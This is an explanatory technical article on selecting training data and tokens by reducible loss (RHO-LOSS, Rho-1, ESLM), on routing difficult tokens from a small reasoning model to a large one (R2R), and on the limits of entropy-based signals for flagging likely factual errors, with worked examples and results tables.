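The method is called RHO-LOSS, short for reducible holdout loss selection. At each step, it draws a large batch of examples at random, scores them all and trains on the highest-scoring tenth.

The rule comes from asking which training example would most improve the model's predictions on the holdout set. Training on each candidate to find out would take far too long. But by Bayes' rule, learning the candidate raises the log probability of the holdout data by exactly as much as learning the holdout data raises the log probability of the candidate. The rule therefore only requires training on the holdout set once and then computing the loss on each candidate.

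The exact rule needs a reference model that is also trained on all the data the main model has been trained on so far. Mindermann and colleagues skip this additional training and use a small reference model. In a test on handwritten digits, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with scores from the closest version of the exact rule they could compute.

The table applies the score to four tokens, with losses in bits.

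| Token | Model's probability | Reference's probability | Model's loss | Reference's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable: "Sweden" after "Vänern is the largest lake in" | 25% | 90% | 2.00 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| Already learnt: "Sweden" after "Stockholm is the capital of" | 95% | 97% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Noisy: a random character in a product code | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.17 | 5.17 | 0 |
| False: "Finland" after "Vänern is the largest lake in" | 20% | 1% | 2.32 | 6.64 | −4.32 |

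Selecting tokens by loss alone would rank the false claim and the random character above the learnable token. The score is the realised loss difference, with the reference model used in place of the true distribution. Contrastive decoding computes the same score for a candidate token, but here the token is one that someone has already written.

The main test used Clothing-1M, a set of over a million web photographs of clothes, many of them wrongly labelled. Averaged over five kinds of image network, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection to reach the same accuracy. With one of them, ResNet-50, RHO-LOSS reached a final accuracy of 72%, compared with 70% for random selection, and used 2.7 times less computation to match random selection's best accuracy. It saves much less computation than steps because the model has to score ten candidates for every one it trains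 on.

The reference can be weaker than the main model. On Clothing-1M it was a smaller network with 62% accuracy. A weak reference can still help because random labels are as unpredictable to it as to any other model. But the score then no longer estimates excess risk, and it can be negative for a good example that the main model already predicts better than the reference does.

### A failed replication in language pretraining

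Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tested RHO-LOSS on BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. They gave every method the same computing time on one type of graphics card. That time included choosing batches, but not training the reference model or running it over the training text.

RHO-LOSS did not beat ordinary training on any of three datasets. After 24 hours on web text, its validation loss was 2.16, compared with 2.10 for ordinary training. A further 12-hour test excluded the time spent selecting data, which had made training take about 5.3 times as long. In that test, RHO-LOSS had a slightly better loss (2.19 against 2.21) but a slightly worse average score on a set of language-understanding tasks (77.2 against 77.8).

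Extra machines could do the scoring in parallel, as Mindermann and colleagues suggest, but the second test shows that selection would have helped little even if scoring had required no computation. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) describes the same overhead, since the main model and the proxy must both process the whole large batch at every step.

One likely reason for the poor result is that RHO-LOSS selects whole examples. A photograph has one label, which is either noisy or not, but a passage of 128 tokens usually mixes learnt, noisy and learnable tokens. Average scores therefore vary less between passages than individual scores do between tokens.

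### Selecting single tokens

*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) applies the same score to individual tokens. The model still reads the full text, but training uses the loss only at the highest-scoring tokens, which are the top 60% for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and the top 70% for one with 7 billion. The model already computes its loss at every token, so the only extra computation needed for selection is the reference model's losses.

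Lin and colleagues first tracked the loss on individual tokens while training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. They attribute the persistently high losses mainly to aleatoric uncertainty. Some may instead come from facts that a model of this size can't learn, which would also keep the loss high throughout training.

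Unlike RHO-LOSS, Rho-1 trains its reference model on carefully chosen text. For mathematics, the text was half a billion tokens of curated and synthetic material, some of it written by GPT models. In the main experiments, the reference model and the model being trained started from the same base model, so they differed in training data but not in size. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

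| Model and test | Trained on all tokens | Trained on selected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B, nine benchmarks | 21.6% | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B, nine benchmarks | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B after fine-tuning, seven benchmarks | 50.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral 7B after fine-tuning, seven benchmarks | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| Llama 2 7B with a 1.1B reference, nine benchmarks | 43.5% | 44.4% |

The gains are large but become much smaller after fine-tuning on worked solutions. A small reference model also helped a larger model very little. In training on 80 billion tokens of general text and code, selection improved TinyLlama's scores by an average of 6.8 points across 15 benchmarks.

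Most of the gain in mathematics seems to come from the curated text used to train the reference. Lin and colleagues also trained a reference on the same web pages as the model and kept tokens where that reference had a low loss or a low entropy. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 21.5% to 23.9% using loss, 23.0% using entropy and 24.8% using both. With the curated reference, TinyLlama averaged 44.1% on the same benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the scoring rules differ, but avoiding unpredictable tokens probably accounts for a small part of the improvement. Selection can also be too strict, as keeping only the half of tokens with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy to 19.8%.

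The score also passes on the reference's biases. Suppose two continuations are equally common and the model correctly gives each 50%, but the reference gives them 70% and 30%. Their scores are 0.49 and −0.74 bits. A cutoff between them would keep every instance of the first continuation and drop every instance of the second. Training on the result would pull the model's correct prediction towards the reference's wrong one.

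Training only on selected tokens is useful if the reference represents the text we want the model to imitate. But Lin and colleagues found that the loss on unselected tokens rose significantly. The usual argument for calibration also depends on training on all the text, so a model trained this way may not be calibrated on ordinary text.

### Later comparisons

*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) compared Rho-1 with ordinary training on GPT-2 models trained from scratch. With 124 million parameters and the same amount of compute, both methods averaged 38.5% on nine benchmarks. The paper's own method, which uses no reference model and keeps the passages and tokens with the highest loss or entropy, scored 39.4% and 39.0%. The larger lead, 0.9 points, is about the size of the sampling error, so this is weak evidence that selection without a reference model works better. It is stronger evidence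 that Rho-1's gains don't automatically carry over to small models trained from scratch, although Rho-1 may have been tuned less than the paper's own method.

None of these methods saved time. Ordinary training reached the target loss in 5.3 hours, while ESLM took 9.9 to 11.7 hours and Rho-1 took nearly twice as long as ESLM. Graphics processors handle regular blocks of data much better than scattered tokens, so skipping tokens reduces training time by less than it reduces the number of operations.

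Researchers have since applied token selection to fine-tuning. *ssToken* (2025) describes the improvements from reference-based selection as substantial but calls for more practical methods. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), a paper on instruction tuning, still uses Rho-1 as a baseline and adjusts it to keep about as many tokens as the paper's own method.

Lin and colleagues tested models of at most 7 billion parameters on fewer than 100 billion tokens. They note that very large models may learn to focus on useful text without help. The evidence for selection by excess loss is therefore strongest for adapting an existing model to a subject with a small amount of good text available.

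### Calling a larger model for a few tokens

A small model can also generate most of an answer and leave the difficult tokens to a large one. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this with two reasoning models from DeepSeek, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. A small network called a router decides whether the large model should replace each token that the small model proposes.

They built the router's training labels as follows:

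1. The large model writes a complete answer.
2. The small model reads that answer and predicts each next token. If its top choice matches the large model's, the token is "identical".
3. Where they differ, the large model continues from the small model's choice to the end of the sentence.
4. Another model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, compares this sentence with the original. If the difference changes the meaning, logic or conclusion, the token is "divergent". Otherwise it is "neutral".

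For example, writing "let us" instead of "let's" is a neutral difference. A difference is divergent in the case where the large model generates a comment that a square is hard to calculate and then rewrites the problem, while the small model's choice leads directly to a number.

The models' top choices differed at 10.8% of 7.6 million tokens, and 4.9% of all the tokens were labelled divergent. The divergent share was 2.8% in mathematics, 4.7% in code and 9.7% in question answering. Fu and colleagues checked the labels on 17 competition problems that the large model had solved. They could still solve 16 of them when they used the large model only at divergent tokens.

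The router has 56 million parameters. It receives the small model's last-layer activations, its 100 highest logits and the proposed token. The table shows average accuracy on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions. The compute figure is the average number of active parameters per token, in billions, multiplied by the number of tokens per answer, in thousands.

| System | Accuracy | Active parameters per token (billions) | Cost |
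|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 10% | 1.5 | 42 |
| 7B model | 28% | 7.0 | 154 |
| 14B model | 43% | 14.0 | 234 |
| 32B model | 50% | 32.0 | 537 |
| Best router that assigns whole questions | 31% | 14.3 | 311 |
| R2R | 46% | 5.6 | 103 |

R2R used the large model for 11% to 15% of tokens and kept 92% of that model's accuracy with about a fifth of the computation. On the mathematics problems, it generated tokens 2.8 times as fast as the large model alone. It was also somewhat faster than two versions of speculative decoding, in which the large model checks every token that a smaller one drafts. The computation figures exclude the 2.3 days that eight graphics processors spent on labelling, and both models must stay in memory.

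On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 55% to 40% when Fu and colleagues trained the router to call the large model at every differing token, because the router used calls on harmless differences in wording. Accuracy fell to 42% when the router received only the activations. The activations determine the logits, but a small router can't easily recompute the logits from them. This fits the earlier result that a linear probe on activations can do worse than the entropy the model already provides.

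### Divergence is not ignorance

A divergent token isn't necessarily one where the small model lacks knowledge. The table compares R2R's labels with the entropy labels of Ahdritz and colleagues.

| Situation | Entropy label | R2R label |
|---|---|---|
| Small model unsure, large model certain, same top choice | Epistemic | Identical |
| Small model unsure, large model certain, different top choices | Epistemic | Divergent if the meaning changes |
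| Both unsure, each starts a different valid solution | Aleatoric-like | Divergent |
| Small model confident and wrong, large model confident and right | None, since the small model's entropy is too low | Divergent |

R2R's label marks whether the next token would take the small model off the large model's path. That path is the reference even when the large model is wrong. The label also covers confident mistakes, which the entropy label leaves out. But the small model's entropy was on average 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as elsewhere, so in most of these cases it was probably uncertain.

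False alarms also do less harm in routing than in flagging errors. On the mathematics problems, R2R called the large model for 12.4% of tokens, more than four times the share of divergent tokens in its mathematical training data. If that share was similar in the test, fewer than a quarter of the calls were necessary. An unnecessary call only uses some extra computation, but a user who found that three quarters of the highlighted words in an answer were fine would soon ignore the highlighting.

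### Highlighting or resampling doubtful words

Ahdritz and colleagues propose using their probes while a model generates text. When a probe predicts that a larger model would be certain where the small model is unsure, the program could highlight the token for the user, or go back and sample again. Developers could also fine-tune the model to avoid such tokens. The researchers expect most false statements to arise when a model samples a token where it lacks the relevant knowledge, although false claims in the training text cause some.

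Ahdritz and colleagues tested only part of this proposal. They measured how well probes predict a larger model's entropy on existing text, but not whether the statements flagged in a model's own writing are false. They acknowledge that the probes' low recall on ordinary text is already a practical obstacle. The tests of REAL sampling did check facts and showed modest benefits, but they used an extrapolated entropy rather than a probe, so they don't show how well a probe would do.

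Even a perfect detector of ignorance would flag many true statements, because it detects whether the model is guessing, not whether the guess is wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues give an example in which a model completes "Vänern is the largest lake in" with "Sweden" 40% of the time, "Norway" 40% and "Europe" 20%. The detector would flag all three, including the correct answer, "Sweden".

Drawing again doesn't help either, since the second draw comes from the same distribution and is right 40% of the time. Forbidding the word drawn first lowers that to 37%, because the program sometimes discards the correct word, "Sweden". Going back further might help if the model then writes a sentence that doesn't name a country. Taking the token from the larger model would help more, but the larger model has to be available.

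### Errors that token-level signals miss

The risk of an error can be spread over many tokens, none of which looks suspicious. Suppose a sentence contains ten facts, each expressed by one token, and the model assigns 90% probability to the right token each time. If the other 10% goes to a single alternative, the entropy at each of these tokens is 0.47 bits, far below the band from 2 to 3 bits used in most of the probe experiments. Yet the chance that the whole sentence is right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

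Adding up the excess risk would reveal the problem in this example, because the 0.15 bits at each token total 1.52 bits over the sentence, or −log₂ 0.35. In real text, the total would also include differences in wording that don't affect whether the sentence is true. Ahdritz and colleagues leave sentence-level uncertainty aside, but they suggest that one can often find a single token that determines the model's answer.

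That token may come at a point where many continuations are plausible. Suppose the small model gives "salty" a probability of 1% after "Vänern is", the reference gives it 0.01%, and both spread the rest of their probability in the same way over words such as "a" and "located". Their entropies are nearly the same and the divergence is only 0.014 bits, so neither measure would flag the false statement if the small model happened to write "salty".

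The probability of the written word is more informative here, because the reference gives "salty" a probability 100 times lower than the small model does. Ahdritz and colleagues say that the most useful version of their task would be to predict this difference for every possible token, but they chose the simpler task of predicting entropy. A low probability under the reference doesn't prove that a word is an error, because a true but unusual word can also have a low probability.

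Confident mistakes are even harder to flag because they fall outside the entropy band. Training a probe on the divergence or on labels like R2R's would include these mistakes, but they are rare in base models, so the probe would have few examples to learn from. Running the larger model would expose a mistake if that model gets the answer right.
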